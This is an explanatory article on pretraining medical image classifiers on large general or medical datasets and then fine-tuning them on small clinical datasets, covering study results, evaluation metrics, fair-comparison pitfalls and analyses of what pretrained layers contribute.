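# Pretraining on wide datasets and fine-tuning on narrow clinical ones: generalisation against specialisation

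## What are wide pretraining and narrow fine-tuning?

Most developers of neural networks for medical image analysis now train them in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. In pretraining, a network trains on a large source dataset, which may hold photographs of animals and furniture or X-rays from dozens of hospitals. In fine-tuning, it trains further on the target dataset, a much smaller collection of clinical images for the task the finished model will perform. Labelled clinical images are scarce because only experts can label them and privacy rules restrict sharing, so developers pretrain on other images to make up for the shortage. Researchers disagree about whether to use the largest and most varied collection available or images that resemble the clinical task.

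A hospital team might have about 1,000 chest CT images, each labelled as normal or as one of three types of lung cancer. Kršul, Vičević and colleagues (2026) used a similar public dataset in *ImageNet, RadiologyNET, or RadImageNet?*, and removing duplicates reduced it from 1,000 images to 944. The team has four options. It can train a model from scratch, starting with random weights and using only its own images, or it can fine-tune one of three kinds of pretrained model. A general model is pretrained on photographs or web images of every kind, a broad medical model on many kinds of medical image, and a specialist model on a single kind, such as CT scans for this team or retinal images for RETFound, a well-known specialist model for eye disease.

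### What happens in each stage

A neural network turns an image into an answer by a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and training changes them. A convolutional network, such as ResNet-50, slides small filters across the image. A vision transformer, such as ViT-B, cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other. ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights, and ViT-B has about 86 million.

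Pretraining starts from small random weights. The network processes a batch of images, and a loss function measures how far its outputs are from the correct ones. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the loss. An optimiser adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and the cycle repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times.

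The correct outputs can come from people. In ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most pretrained models of the past decade, every image has one of 1,000 labels, such as a breed of dog. Self-supervised learning instead derives the correct outputs from the images themselves. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes the main methods. In contrastive learning, the software makes two altered copies of each image, and the loss is lower when the outputs are similar for copies of the same image and dissimilar for different images. Distillation methods, such as DINOv2, train a student network to match the output of a teacher network, which doesn't require comparing different images. Masked autoencoding hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. Because none of these methods needs an annotator, the source dataset can be as large as the developers can afford to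 collect and process.

Before fine-tuning, developers replace the network's last layer. In a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, this layer converts 2,048 features, the numerical summary that the earlier layers produce, into scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It has 2,048 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,049,000 weights. The hospital team replaces it with a layer that has four outputs and 2,048 × 4 + 4 = 8,196 random weights, and carries over the other 23.5 million weights from pretraining.

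Next the team chooses which weights to update. Training only the new layer and freezing everything else is called linear probing. Updating every weight, as Kršul and colleagues did, is full fine-tuning, and partial methods such as LoRA lie in between. The second stage is short in every case. Kršul and colleagues trained on about 70% of their 944 CT images in batches of 32, which makes roughly 21 updates per pass and at most about 2,100 in the 100 passes they allowed. A single pass through ImageNet at the same batch size takes about 40,600 updates.

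Why should the starting weights matter so much? Plested and Gedeon (2022), in *Deep transfer learning for image classification*, set out the problem in terms of risk. Training lowers the average loss on the images at hand,

R(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the network, xᵢ an image, yᵢ its correct label, ℓ the loss and n the number of images. The hospital cares about the average loss over all future patients. With millions of varied images, the training average is a good estimate of it. With 700, a network of 25 million weights can push the training average close to zero by fitting quirks of those particular images. Plested and Gedeon therefore treat pretraining as a constraint: weights that already respond to edges and textures need only small changes, and a short second stage gives them little chance to drift towards the quirks. The constraint can also do harm. If source and target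 have too little in common, the fine-tuned model may end up worse than the same model trained from scratch, an outcome known as negative transfer.

### Size, variety and closeness

The word "wide" conflates three properties of a source dataset. Size is the number of images. Variety is the range of what the images cover, including imaging techniques, body parts, diseases, hospitals and scanners. Closeness is how much the images resemble those in the target dataset, so it depends on both datasets.

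The size of a dataset doesn't determine its variety. *Vision Foundation Models in Radiology* (Vergara-Richart, Rafael-Palou and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 67 pretrained models. One was trained on 36 million image slices, all from MRI scans of the heart. MedSAM, a model for outlining structures, was trained on only 1.1 million slices, but they came from ten kinds of imaging, including skin photographs and tissue slides. A dataset can also be wide in one respect and narrow in another. Of the 67 models, 34 covered a single region of the body, while 56 drew on data from more than one hospital.

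How close a pretraining dataset is to the clinical one depends on the task. RadImageNet, a labelled radiology collection, is 21.6% CT and contains no X-rays. RadiologyNET, a larger collection, is 53.7% CT and less than 3% plain X-rays. RadiologyNET is therefore closer to the hospital team's chest CT images, but neither collection is close to X-rays of bone fractures. Even a shared imaging technique may not be enough. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) treats the benefit of pretraining on chest X-rays for dental X-rays as an open question, because the anatomy and field of view differ so much.

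The general collections are by far the largest. *Foundation model-based haemoglobin concentration estimation and anaemia risk assessment* puts the DINOv2 collection at 142 million images, and *Health system learning enables generalist neuroimaging models* puts the collection for DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, at 1.7 billion. The table compares them with some medical collections.

| Source dataset | Contents | Approximate size |
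|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ImageNet-1K) | Photographs in 1,000 labelled classes | 1.3 million |
| ImageNet-21k | Photographs in about 21,000 labelled classes | 14 million |
| DINOv2 collection | Web photographs, no labels used | 142 million |
| JFT-300M | Web images with automatic labels, internal to Google | 300 million |
| DINOv3 collection | Web images, no labels used | 1.7 billion |
| RETFound, photograph version | Retinal photographs | 904,000 |
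| RadImageNet | MRI, ultrasound and CT | 1.3 million |
| RadiologyNET | CT, MRI and three X-ray techniques | 1.9 million |
| BiomedCLIP collection | Biomedical images with captions from PubMed | 15 million |

"ImageNet" without a suffix usually means the 1,000-class version, but *Understanding the Tricks of Deep Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) reports that authors often don't specify which version they used.

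Clinical datasets are of another order. Laçi, Sevrani and Iqbal (2025), in *Deep learning approaches for classification tasks in medical X-ray, MRI, and ultrasound*, reviewed 80 studies and found that half used between 1,000 and 10,000 images; only 6.25% had more than 100,000. Some are far smaller. Goodmaker, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, found that 27 of 127 studies relied on the same 131 photographs of lips and tongues. (Counts across techniques need some care, because one CT scan can contain hundreds of slices and authors count sometimes scans, sometimes slices.)

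When a team compares DINOv3 with a specialist CT model, the pretraining datasets differ in size, variety and closeness to the target data, so the team cannot tell from the scores which difference mattered. One question Plested and Gedeon listed for transfer learning research to answer is whether to use more source data or more closely related source data.

### Two meanings of generalisation

A model generalises if it works on images outside its training set. Researchers can test this in-distribution, on held-out images from the same source as the target training data, or out-of-distribution, on images from a hospital, scanner or population absent from the fine-tuning data. The two scores can differ widely. In *NeuroPlast*, a chest X-ray classifier reached 97.9% accuracy within its own cohort and 79.5% on images from other countries.

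If images of the same patient are in both the training and test sets, a model can score well on an in-distribution test by recognising the patient. Of the 127 oral-cancer studies, only 13 stated that they had split their data by patient. Kršul and colleagues checked a brain MRI dataset for duplicates and found nine test images that became identical to training images after resizing, because neighbouring slices look so alike. They moved the nine into the training set, but this check would have missed slices that differed by a few pixels.

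Out-of-distribution tests also vary in strictness. *From Algorithmic Performance to Clinical Translation*, a review of dental imaging, distinguishes between tests on new images from the same workflow and tests across centres, scanners and annotation protocols. Both kinds remain uncommon. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, could confirm independent external validation in 173 of 705 studies (24.5%), and Goodmaker and colleagues found it in 11 of 127. Broad definitions of generalisation can make such tests seem more common. Vergara-Richart and colleagues report that 97% of the 67 radiology models had been tested for generalisation, but they include tests on a new disease or a new task. Only 23 of the models had been explicitly tested across hospitals, and four across scanners.

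### How AUC and the Dice score work

For classification, most studies report the AUC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a model gives three diseased patients scores of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and four healthy people 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one diseased and one healthy person. The diseased patient has the higher score in every pair but one (0.40 against 0.45), so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

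The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay high at a new hospital even when false alarms increase. If a different scanner raises every score by 0.25, the AUC stays at 0.92. But suppose doctors act on any score above 0.5. Before the change, the model flagged two of the three diseased patients and none of the four healthy people. It now flags all three patients and two of the healthy people. The X-ray classifier in *NeuroPlast* shows the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.949 on the outside images but false alarms for about 41% of the healthy cases.

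The Dice score is the usual measure for segmentation, in which a model outlines an organ or a tumour. It is twice the overlap between the predicted and reference outlines, divided by the sum of their areas. If the model marks 120 pixels and an expert marks 100, with 88 in common, the score is 2 × 88 / (120 + 100) = 0.80, or 80 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The same error lowers the score more for small structures. Missing three pixels gives a score of 0.70 when both outlines contain 10 pixels, but 0.997 when both contain 1,000. The F1-score, which some classification studies report, applies the same formula to cases instead of pixels.

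### What a fair comparison holds equal

Suppose the hospital team tries two of its options and one scores higher. The difference reflects the source datasets only if little else changed.

Model size and pretraining method are the hardest to match, because developers usually release one finished model rather than a matched set. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* fine-tuned the same ViT-B architecture from ImageNet-21k, DINOv2 and DINOv3 weights. This kept model size at about 86 million parameters, but the pretraining method still varied, since the ImageNet-21k model was trained on labels and the DINO models by self-supervision. A mammography benchmark, *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, compared a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet with DINOv2 and attributes any advantage of DINOv2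 to self-supervised learning. That conclusion does not follow, because DINOv2 also has over three times as many parameters, a different architecture and about a hundred times as many source images.

Tuning effort is the work of finding good training settings, especially the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Kršul and colleagues gave every starting point the same fixed learning rate. This keeps the comparison simple, but identical settings are not quite equal effort, because a rate that suits one set of weights may work badly for another. The alternative is to give each starting point the same number of trials and use the best settings found for each. Kršul and colleagues themselves cite a replication of the original RadImageNet study whose results changed with such settings.

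The comparison also needs a strong baseline. *A Survey of the Impact of Self-Supervised Pretraining for Diagnostic Tasks* (2023) found that the vast majority of the methods it covered had been compared only with random starting weights. A method that beats random weights may still do no better than ordinary ImageNet weights.

Every option should be tested on the same images, and each training run should be repeated, because the order of the images and the random initial weights of the new layer both affect the result. *ModAn-MulSupCon* (2025) compared five starting points on one fixed division of each dataset into five parts, tested on each part in turn, and ran the whole procedure ten times. Kršul and colleagues also used ten runs, and one network failed in nine of them, so a team that trained it only once could have seen just the successful run. Repeating the training does not reduce the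 uncertainty that comes from a small test set. An accuracy of 90% on 189 images, about a fifth of 944, has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

### How common each starting point is

ImageNet weights have been the usual choice for years. *Transfusion* (2019) described "almost universal adoption" across medical specialties, and in September 2026 the study of dental X-rays called ImageNet the "common default". Some researchers still train from scratch. In the review by Laçi and colleagues, 36% of the studies used a convolutional network of their own design, which would normally have no published weights to start from.

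The balance between broad and specialist medical models is easiest to see in radiology. Of the 67 models that Vergara-Richart and colleagues catalogued, 39 used a single imaging technique and 26 combined several. Forty-eight of the 67 used self-supervised pretraining. The catalogue excludes ordinary ImageNet networks and models trained from scratch, so it shows which medical models researchers build, not which models a typical hospital team picks. Phuntsho and colleagues came closer to measuring actual use by counting studies that adapted a large pretrained model to medical images. They found 26 in 2023, 261 in 2025 and 288 in the first seven months of 2026, but the studies described their pretraining data too unevenly for a reliable tally by source.

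The four options also overlap in practice. Developers built fifteen of the 67 radiology models by taking the Segment Anything Model, a general model for outlining objects in photographs, and training it further on medical images.

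## Does pretraining beat training from scratch on a clinical dataset?

Pretraining usually beats training from scratch, but the published gains range from nothing to more than 20 percentage points of accuracy. Much of the spread comes from the number of labelled images and the kind of network, and some comes from how much effort the researchers put into the from-scratch model.

### A large study that found little gain

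In 2019, *Transfusion* tested ImageNet weights on two target datasets far larger than most hospitals could collect. The first had about 250,000 training photographs of the retina, and the models had to detect diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels) serious enough for referral. The second, CheXpert, is a public collection of about 223,000 chest X-rays, and the models had to recognise five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs.

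The researchers trained two standard convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and four simple ones of their own with four or five convolutional layers. The standard networks had about 23 million weights each, and the simple ones had between 1.1 and 8.5 million. They trained each network three times from random weights and three times from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

On the retinal photographs, ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.964 from scratch and 0.967 with ImageNet weights. Inception-v3 went from 0.966 to 0.967, and none of the simple networks gained more than 0.001. The X-ray results were mixed. Averaged over the five conditions, ResNet-50 scored 0.835 from scratch and 0.832 with pretraining, a difference well within the variation between runs.

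The researchers also trained ResNet-50 on smaller subsets of the retinal photographs:

| Training images | AUC from scratch | AUC with ImageNet weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.922 | 0.946 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.933 | 0.948 | 0.015 |
| 50,000 | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.001 |
| About 250,000 | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.003 |

The pretrained ResNet-50, fine-tuned on 5,000 labelled photographs, did better than one trained from scratch on 10,000 and worse than one trained from scratch on 50,000. On this task, a model trained from scratch would therefore need between two and ten times as many labelled photographs to match the pretrained one.

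The gain also depended on the network. With the same 5,000 images, a simple network of 8.5 million weights reached 0.936 from scratch and 0.939 with pretraining. *Transfusion* concluded that pretraining mainly helps networks that are too large for the dataset. A team that could not use pretrained weights would therefore do better with a smaller network, which recovers 0.014 of the 0.024 that ResNet-50 gained from pretraining. The pretrained ResNet-50 was still the best model on 5,000 images. The researchers tried only two of their four simple networks on that many images. They expected the smallest ones to gain even less, but did not show it.

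### Which networks gain most

*CheXtransfer* (Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2021) later complicated the point about size. It trained 16 convolutional networks on the same CheXpert X-rays, with and without ImageNet weights. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 again gained nothing, but 12 of the 16 networks gained, and the average gain was about 0.015. Smaller networks tended to gain more. MobileNetV2, with 2.2 million weights, gained 0.040, while ResNet-101, with 44.5 million, gained 0.013. *Transfusion*'s own X-ray scores fit these results better than its conclusion does. Averaged over the five conditions, its smallest network gained 0.012 and one of its larger simple networks gained 0.018.

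Size may not be the cause, though. Ke and colleagues trained for only three passes through the data, and the small networks that gained so much from pretraining might have caught up without it if trained for longer. Size also hardly mattered within a single design. DenseNet-201 gained only 0.002 more than DenseNet-121, which has less than half as many weights, so differences between designs seem to have driven the overall trend. *Transfusion*'s view does have some support from outside medicine, where *Infrared Object Detection with Ultra Small ConvNets* (2025) found that random starting weights became competitive once a network was extremely small.

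The choice between a convolutional network and a transformer mattered more. Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrained ViTs Yield Versatile Representations For Medical Images*, compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They trained each model five times on five target datasets and tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of starting point. Each cell below gives the median score from scratch, then the median score with ImageNet weights.

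| Target dataset | Images | Measure | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | 3,662 | Kappa | 0.849 → 0.893 | 0.687 → 0.896 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | AUC | 0.916 → 0.954 | 0.906 → 0.949 |
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | Recall | 0.660 → 0.810 | 0.579 → 0.844 |
| Chest X-rays (CheXpert) | 224,316 | AUC | 0.796 → 0.801 | 0.762 → 0.794 |
| Lymph node tissue | 327,680 | AUC | 0.943 → 0.960 | 0.921 → 0.964 |

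(Kappa measures agreement with the reference grades after allowing for chance, and recall is the share of cases that a model finds. Neither is on the same scale as AUC.)

The transformer did worse than ResNet-50 on all five datasets when both were trained from scratch. When both started from ImageNet weights, they performed about equally, so pretraining helped the transformer more on every dataset. Matsoukas and colleagues attribute this to the assumptions built into each design. A convolutional network's sliding filters suit most images even before training, whereas a transformer has to learn which patches to relate, and a clinical dataset may not have enough images for that.

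The table also shows that the number of images only roughly predicts the gain from pretraining. ResNet-50 gained more on 328,000 tissue images than on 224,000 X-rays. Its largest gain in recall, 0.150, came on a skin dataset seven times the size of the retinal one.

### Why a 2025 benchmark found much larger gains

Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, reported far larger benefits from pretraining than *Transfusion* did, also on eye images. They trained 12 or 13 model configurations on each of four tasks. One task used optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces grey cross-sections of the retina, and the other three used colour photographs. The accuracies below are averaged separately over all the pretrained models and all the models trained from scratch.

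| Task | Images | From scratch | Pretrained | Accuracy gain | AUC gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight classes on OCT | 24,000 | 91.8% | 96.9% | 5.2 points | 0.01 |
| Glaucoma | 114,381 | 81.5% | 90.7% | 9.1 points | 0.07 |
| Diabetic macular oedema | 2,264 | 87.4% | 98.1% | 10.7 points | 0.07 |
| Diabetic retinopathy grades | 143,669 | 48.7% | 67.1% | 18.4 points | 0.10 |

The largest gain came on the largest dataset, the reverse of what *Transfusion* found for the same disease. Isztl and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps more on difficult tasks, and that ImageNet features suit colour photographs better than grey OCT scans. Both explanations are plausible, but the four tasks differ in size, difficulty, colour and number of classes, so the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. The retinopathy dataset is also smaller than it looks, because its compilers increased its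 size by about 55% by adding altered copies of images. It has at most about 93,000 distinct photographs.

Part of the disagreement with *Transfusion* comes from the choice of measure. On OCT, pretraining raised accuracy by 5.2 points but AUC by only 0.006, because the from-scratch models already ranked the cases almost perfectly. That AUC gain is close to ResNet-50's gain of 0.003 in *Transfusion*. The choice of measure does not explain the disagreement on the other three tasks, where the AUC gains were at least ten times as large.

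Transformers gain more from pretraining than convolutional networks do. Isztl and colleagues trained three transformers and one convolutional network, ConvNeXt, both from scratch and with pretraining. On macular oedema, pretraining raised the transformer SwinV2 from 79.0% to 99.2%, a gain of 20 points, while ConvNeXt gained about 4. On glaucoma, the gains were about 20 and 7.5 points respectively. ConvNeXt trained from scratch also beat a pretrained transformer, the small version of DINOv2, on macular oedema, by 94.7% to 93.0%.

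The pretrained averages also include DINOv2 and the specialist model RETFound, which had no from-scratch counterparts. Excluding them changes the gain from pretraining only slightly. With the four matched architectures alone, it is 5.8 points on OCT, 10.1 on glaucoma and 18.8 on retinopathy.

A weak baseline probably accounts for much of the rest. Every model trained for 100 passes in batches of 256. On macular oedema, with roughly 1,600 training images, that is fewer than 700 updates, which is very few for a transformer starting from random weights. The retinopathy models had about 45,000 updates, so a shortage of updates is a less likely explanation there. Their accuracy was still poor. About 48% of the images in that dataset show no retinopathy, so always giving that answer would have been about as accurate as the average from-scratch model, and ViT-B reached only 41.8%. The models had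 learned something, since their average AUC was 0.81, but their low accuracy looks more like the result of poor training than a fair measure of what models can learn from that many photographs. Even ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, gained at least 11 points from pretraining on this task, so the weakness was not confined to transformers.

The training settings may have contributed to the 18-point gain from pretraining. Isztl and colleagues used almost no augmentation (random flips, crops and colour changes that add variety to a small dataset). They gave the from-scratch models learning rates equal to or slightly above those of the pretrained ones, whereas Matsoukas and colleagues found that randomly initialised models needed a rate ten times as high. The gain over a carefully tuned from-scratch model would probably be smaller.

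Isztl and colleagues also trained each model only once and reported its accuracy at the best of the 100 passes, measured on the same images they used to pick that pass. Single runs make each gap uncertain, though chance is unlikely to have lowered the from-scratch models' scores on all four tasks. Picking the best pass inflates every score, but it tends to help models whose accuracy varies most between passes, so it may have raised the from-scratch scores more than the pretrained ones.

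### What happens with longer training

Pretraining reliably shortens fine-tuning. In *Transfusion*, pretrained networks reached a given AUC in fewer updates than networks trained from scratch, even where the final scores were nearly the same. Part of the speed-up came from the scale of the pretrained weights rather than from learned image features.

Research on photographs suggested that the main benefit of pretraining may be faster training. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained networks to find and outline objects. Networks trained from scratch did as well as pretrained ones when given enough extra updates, even with a tenth of the training images. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (2021) found that, on the same kind of task, pretrained transformers needed about 100 passes through the training data and those trained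 from scratch needed about 400. With that longer training, the transformers trained from scratch did better than those pretrained on ImageNet labels.

The same may not hold for clinical images. A photograph with many outlined objects gives a network much more to learn from than an X-ray with a few yes-or-no labels, and extra passes over a small dataset can make overfitting worse. But the results mean that in a comparison with a short, fixed training schedule, a network that learns slowly can look like one that learns poorly.

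The same question applies to *From pre-training to downstream performance* (Krones, May 2026). Krones fine-tuned pretrained models on 75,312 chest X-rays for 30 passes, on the view that fine-tuning should be a brief adjustment, and gave the from-scratch models the same 30 passes. Averaged over five runs and 14 labels, ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.751 from scratch and 0.803 with ImageNet weights. ViT-small, a small vision transformer, had 0.648 and 0.778. On the five conditions used in *Transfusion*, ImageNet weights raised the AUC by 0.029 for ResNet-50 and 0.128 for ViT-small.

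Another of Krones's experiments suggests that the transformer could have learned much more from the X-rays. Krones first trained a ViT-small from random weights, using 1,000 passes of self-supervised learning on 100,000 images from the same collection. After the usual 30 passes with labels, it reached 0.802 without any training on photographs. The collection has only about 112,000 images, so the 100,000 must have included some from the test set, though without their labels. This overlap probably didn't matter much, because self-supervised learning on X-rays from another hospital gave 0.797.

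For a single hospital, pretraining saves only a modest amount of computing time, which is worth less than the labels it saves. Isztl and colleagues' runs took between two and eight hours each, and a team can download ImageNet weights instead of doing the pretraining itself.

### When the gain is large, small or absent

Pretraining most clearly helps when a vision transformer is trained on an ordinary clinical dataset with a short schedule. Krones's results suggest that this holds for datasets of tens of thousands of images, not just a few hundred. The benefit also carried over to hospitals whose images were not used in training. On X-rays from Vietnam, Spain and Stanford, ImageNet weights added between 0.10 and 0.22 to the transformer's AUC, and between 0.02 and 0.07 to ResNet-50's.

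Han and De Wilde (2025), in *OCT Data is All You Need*, found the opposite for a transformer, a ViT trained on OCT scans with four possible labels. With more than 2,000 training images, it reached about 91% accuracy from scratch and between 90% and 91% with weights from ImageNet-21k. With about 400 images, it reached 60% from scratch and 57% with pretraining, although the pretrained model improved faster at first. The smaller test set had only about 100 images, so the difference is about three images, and the standard error of each score is about 5 points. This is weak evidence against pretraining, particularly as the same kind of transformer gained almost 9 points on OCT with pretraining in the benchmark by Isztl and colleagues.

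Transformers don't always depend so heavily on their starting weights. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared small transformers that started from DINOv3 or random weights and were then trained on labelled medical images. The DINOv3 models scored 0.797 on chest X-rays, against 0.784 for those started from random weights, and 0.980 against 0.965 on tissue images. When the models learned by contrasting images instead of from labels, random weights worked just as well on the X-rays, at 0.738 against 0.734 for DINOv3. These gaps are about a tenth of the one Krones measured for a transformer on chest X-rays, so the training method can matter as much as the architecture.

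For convolutional networks, the gain from pretraining is usually moderate with a few thousand images and close to zero with a few hundred thousand, but a very small dataset doesn't guarantee a large gain. *A Vision-Language Model for Focal Liver Lesion Classification* (2025) used only 489 CT slices. Pretraining on ImageNet added about 2.4 points of accuracy for both ResNet-50, which reached 71.7% from scratch, and the smaller ResNet-18, which reached 76.9%. Both gains were smaller than the spread between runs. Switching to the smaller network added about 5 points, so ResNet-18 from scratch beat the pretrained ResNet-50. A team with a few hundred images should therefore try a smaller network as well as pretrained weights.

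None of these medical comparisons shows clear negative transfer from ImageNet. Where the pretrained model did worse, as with ResNet-50 on CheXpert in *Transfusion* and the ViT on 400 OCT scans, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. ImageNet weights are a reasonable default for a two-dimensional task even when the expected gain is close to zero, because trying them takes almost no extra effort.

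## What does the fine-tuned model keep from pretraining?

There are two explanations for why weights trained on photographs help with X-rays or retinal images. The first is feature reuse, in which the early layers of a pretrained network already detect the edges, textures and simple shapes that the clinical task also needs. The second is weight scaling, in which pretraining leaves each layer's weights at a size that speeds up further training, regardless of what the network learned about photographs. Evidence supports both. Scaling accounts for much of the faster training, while most of the gain in accuracy, especially for transformers, depends on the learned features.

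The scale of the weights matters because a signal passes through every layer in turn. If each of 50 layers shrinks it by 10%, about half a percent remains at the end (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). If each enlarges it by 10%, it grows more than a hundredfold. The corrections that backpropagation calculates for the early layers are then also too small or too large, and training becomes slow or unstable. Standard formulas for random starting weights reduce this problem, as do normalisation layers, which rescale the signal inside the network.

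If pretraining helped only by setting the scale of the weights, random weights of the right magnitude would work as well as pretrained ones, and the content of the source images would hardly matter. If it helps through feature reuse, those random weights should lose the benefit, and the gain should be larger when the target images resemble the source images. Fine-tuning should also change the useful layers very little. Researchers have often checked this last prediction, but it is a weak test because a layer can stay the same for other reasons.

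### How to compare two layers

Two networks can compute the same features in a different order or mixture, so comparing their weights one by one reveals little. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares the outputs of their layers instead. A researcher feeds the same images to both networks and records each neuron's outputs. CCA then finds two weighted sums of these outputs, one for a layer in each network, that correlate as strongly as possible across the images. It repeats this for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the average correlation is the similarity score.

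Suppose one network has one neuron for horizontal edges and one for vertical edges. A second network has one neuron that outputs the sum of those two responses and one that outputs their difference. No neuron in one network matches a neuron in the other, but the two layers hold the same information, and CCA gives them a score of 1.

Most later studies use centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each of the two layers being compared, CKA builds a table of how similar the layer's outputs are for every pair of images, then measures how well the two tables agree. CKA scores also have a maximum of 1, but they can't be compared with CCA scores.

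### Layers that stay the same without useful features

*Transfusion* used canonical correlation analysis to compare each layer before and after training on the medical task. The lowest layers changed least in every network. Only the lowest two layers, or the lowest two groups of layers in ResNet-50, stayed clearly closer to their starting state when pretrained than when randomly initialised. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to reuse simple features from pretraining.

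However, the first layer of ResNet-50 also changed little when it started from random weights, which contain no learned features to reuse. The researchers compared pairs of ResNet-50s before and after training, some with two different random starts and others with one random and one pretrained start. In both cases, first layers that were more alike before training were also more alike afterwards (R² of 0.75 and 0.84). A small network of 2.1 million weights showed no such pattern. The researchers attribute the difference to ResNet-50 having far more weights than the task needs, which lets it learn the task without changing its first layer much.

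They also measured how similar two trained ResNet-50s were to each other:

| Part of ResNet-50 | Both started from the same ImageNet weights | Started from different random weights |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.865 | 0.647 |
| Block 1 | 0.559 | 0.369 |
| Block 2 | 0.421 | 0.277 |
| Block 3 | 0.343 | 0.256 |
| Block 4 | 0.313 | 0.276 |

The gap shrinks from about 0.22 in the first layer to 0.04 in the last block, so little of pretraining remains in the upper layers. The gap in the lower layers is harder to interpret because the two pretrained networks began with identical weights and would have stayed similar if the weights in those layers had not changed.

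Pictures of the first-layer filters support the same conclusion. Pretraining on ImageNet produces Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges at a particular angle. ResNet-50 kept them almost unchanged on the retinal task. The small network lost some of its pretrained Gabor filters during fine-tuning and did not develop any when trained from scratch. Its accuracy was almost the same with or without pretraining, so edge detectors of this kind were not essential, at least for that network.

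### Copying some of the weights, or only their scale

*Transfusion* also ran a stronger test by changing the starting weights directly. It copied pretrained weights into the lowest layers of a ResNet-50, started the rest at random and counted the training steps needed to reach an AUC of 0.91 on retinal photographs. Each additional group of pretrained layers shortened training, but adding the first layer shortened it the most.

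In the scaling experiment, every layer started with new random weights drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as that layer's pretrained weights. This preserves the scale of the weights but destroys every pretrained filter. Training was still much faster than from ordinary random weights. Randomly shuffling the pretrained weights gave a similar speed, so the mean and variance seem to capture nearly all of the benefit that doesn't depend on features. The effect was weaker in the small networks. On chest X-rays, this initialisation sped up ResNet-50 training for four of the five conditions.

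The effects on accuracy appear in the paper's appendix. These are the AUCs for ResNet-50 on subsets of the retinal photographs:

| Starting weights | 5,000 images | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.953 | 0.959 |
| Random, with pretrained mean and variance | – | 0.944 | 0.955 | 0.958 |
| Pretrained first layer, rest random | 0.929 | – | – | – |
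| All pretrained | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.957 | 0.960 |

The best evidence for the scaling explanation comes from the experiment with 10,000 images, where scale alone recovered 0.011 of the 0.015 gained from full pretraining. The differences at 50,000 and 100,000 images are too small to divide up reliably, and the researchers did not report the scaling experiment at 5,000 images, where pretraining helped most. At that size, the first layer by itself recovered 0.007 of the 0.024 gain. It therefore contributes more to speed than to accuracy, and most of the accuracy gain must come from the other pretrained layers, through their features, their scale or both.

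Two variations show that the retinal task needed little of the pretrained network. In one, Gabor filters generated from a mathematical formula sped up training as much as the pretrained first layer they replaced. The other kept the pretrained weights up to the second block and halved the width of the layers above, which started with random weights. This slimmer network matched the full pretrained one in accuracy and speed.

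### Removing the features from the images

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, made the pretrained features useless by scrambling the target images. They cut each image into square blocks and shuffled them, reducing the block size down to a single pixel. A shuffled image has the same pixel values as the original but no recognisable edges or shapes. They then trained networks on these images, starting from either ImageNet weights or scratch.

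As the shuffled blocks shrank, accuracy fell for both kinds of network. Pretraining's relative advantage also shrank on photographs and clip art, as feature reuse predicts, but it did not shrink on simple line sketches, which look much less like ImageNet photographs. The pretrained networks learned at a fairly steady pace however small the blocks were, while those trained from scratch slowed down sharply. Edge detectors cannot be much use on an image of shuffled pixels, so some of the speed must come from something other than reusing them, which agrees with the scaling experiment in *Transfusion*.

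Another experiment also separated pretraining's effect on training speed from its effect on accuracy. The researchers saved the ImageNet network at many points during pretraining and fine-tuned from each. The gain in training speed levelled off by the tenth saved version, but final accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about the sixtieth. A short period of pretraining is therefore enough to make a network train quickly, but the features that improve its accuracy take longer to learn.

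Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, and used CKA to measure how similar it remained to the pretrained model. Similarity fell from 0.62 in the first layer to 0.05 in the last block. Two models fine-tuned from the same weights were more similar to each other than to the pretrained model. In the first block, for example, their similarity was 0.82 to each other and 0.46 to the pretrained model, so both had changed in much the same way. Similarity between two models trained from scratch never exceeded 0.05.

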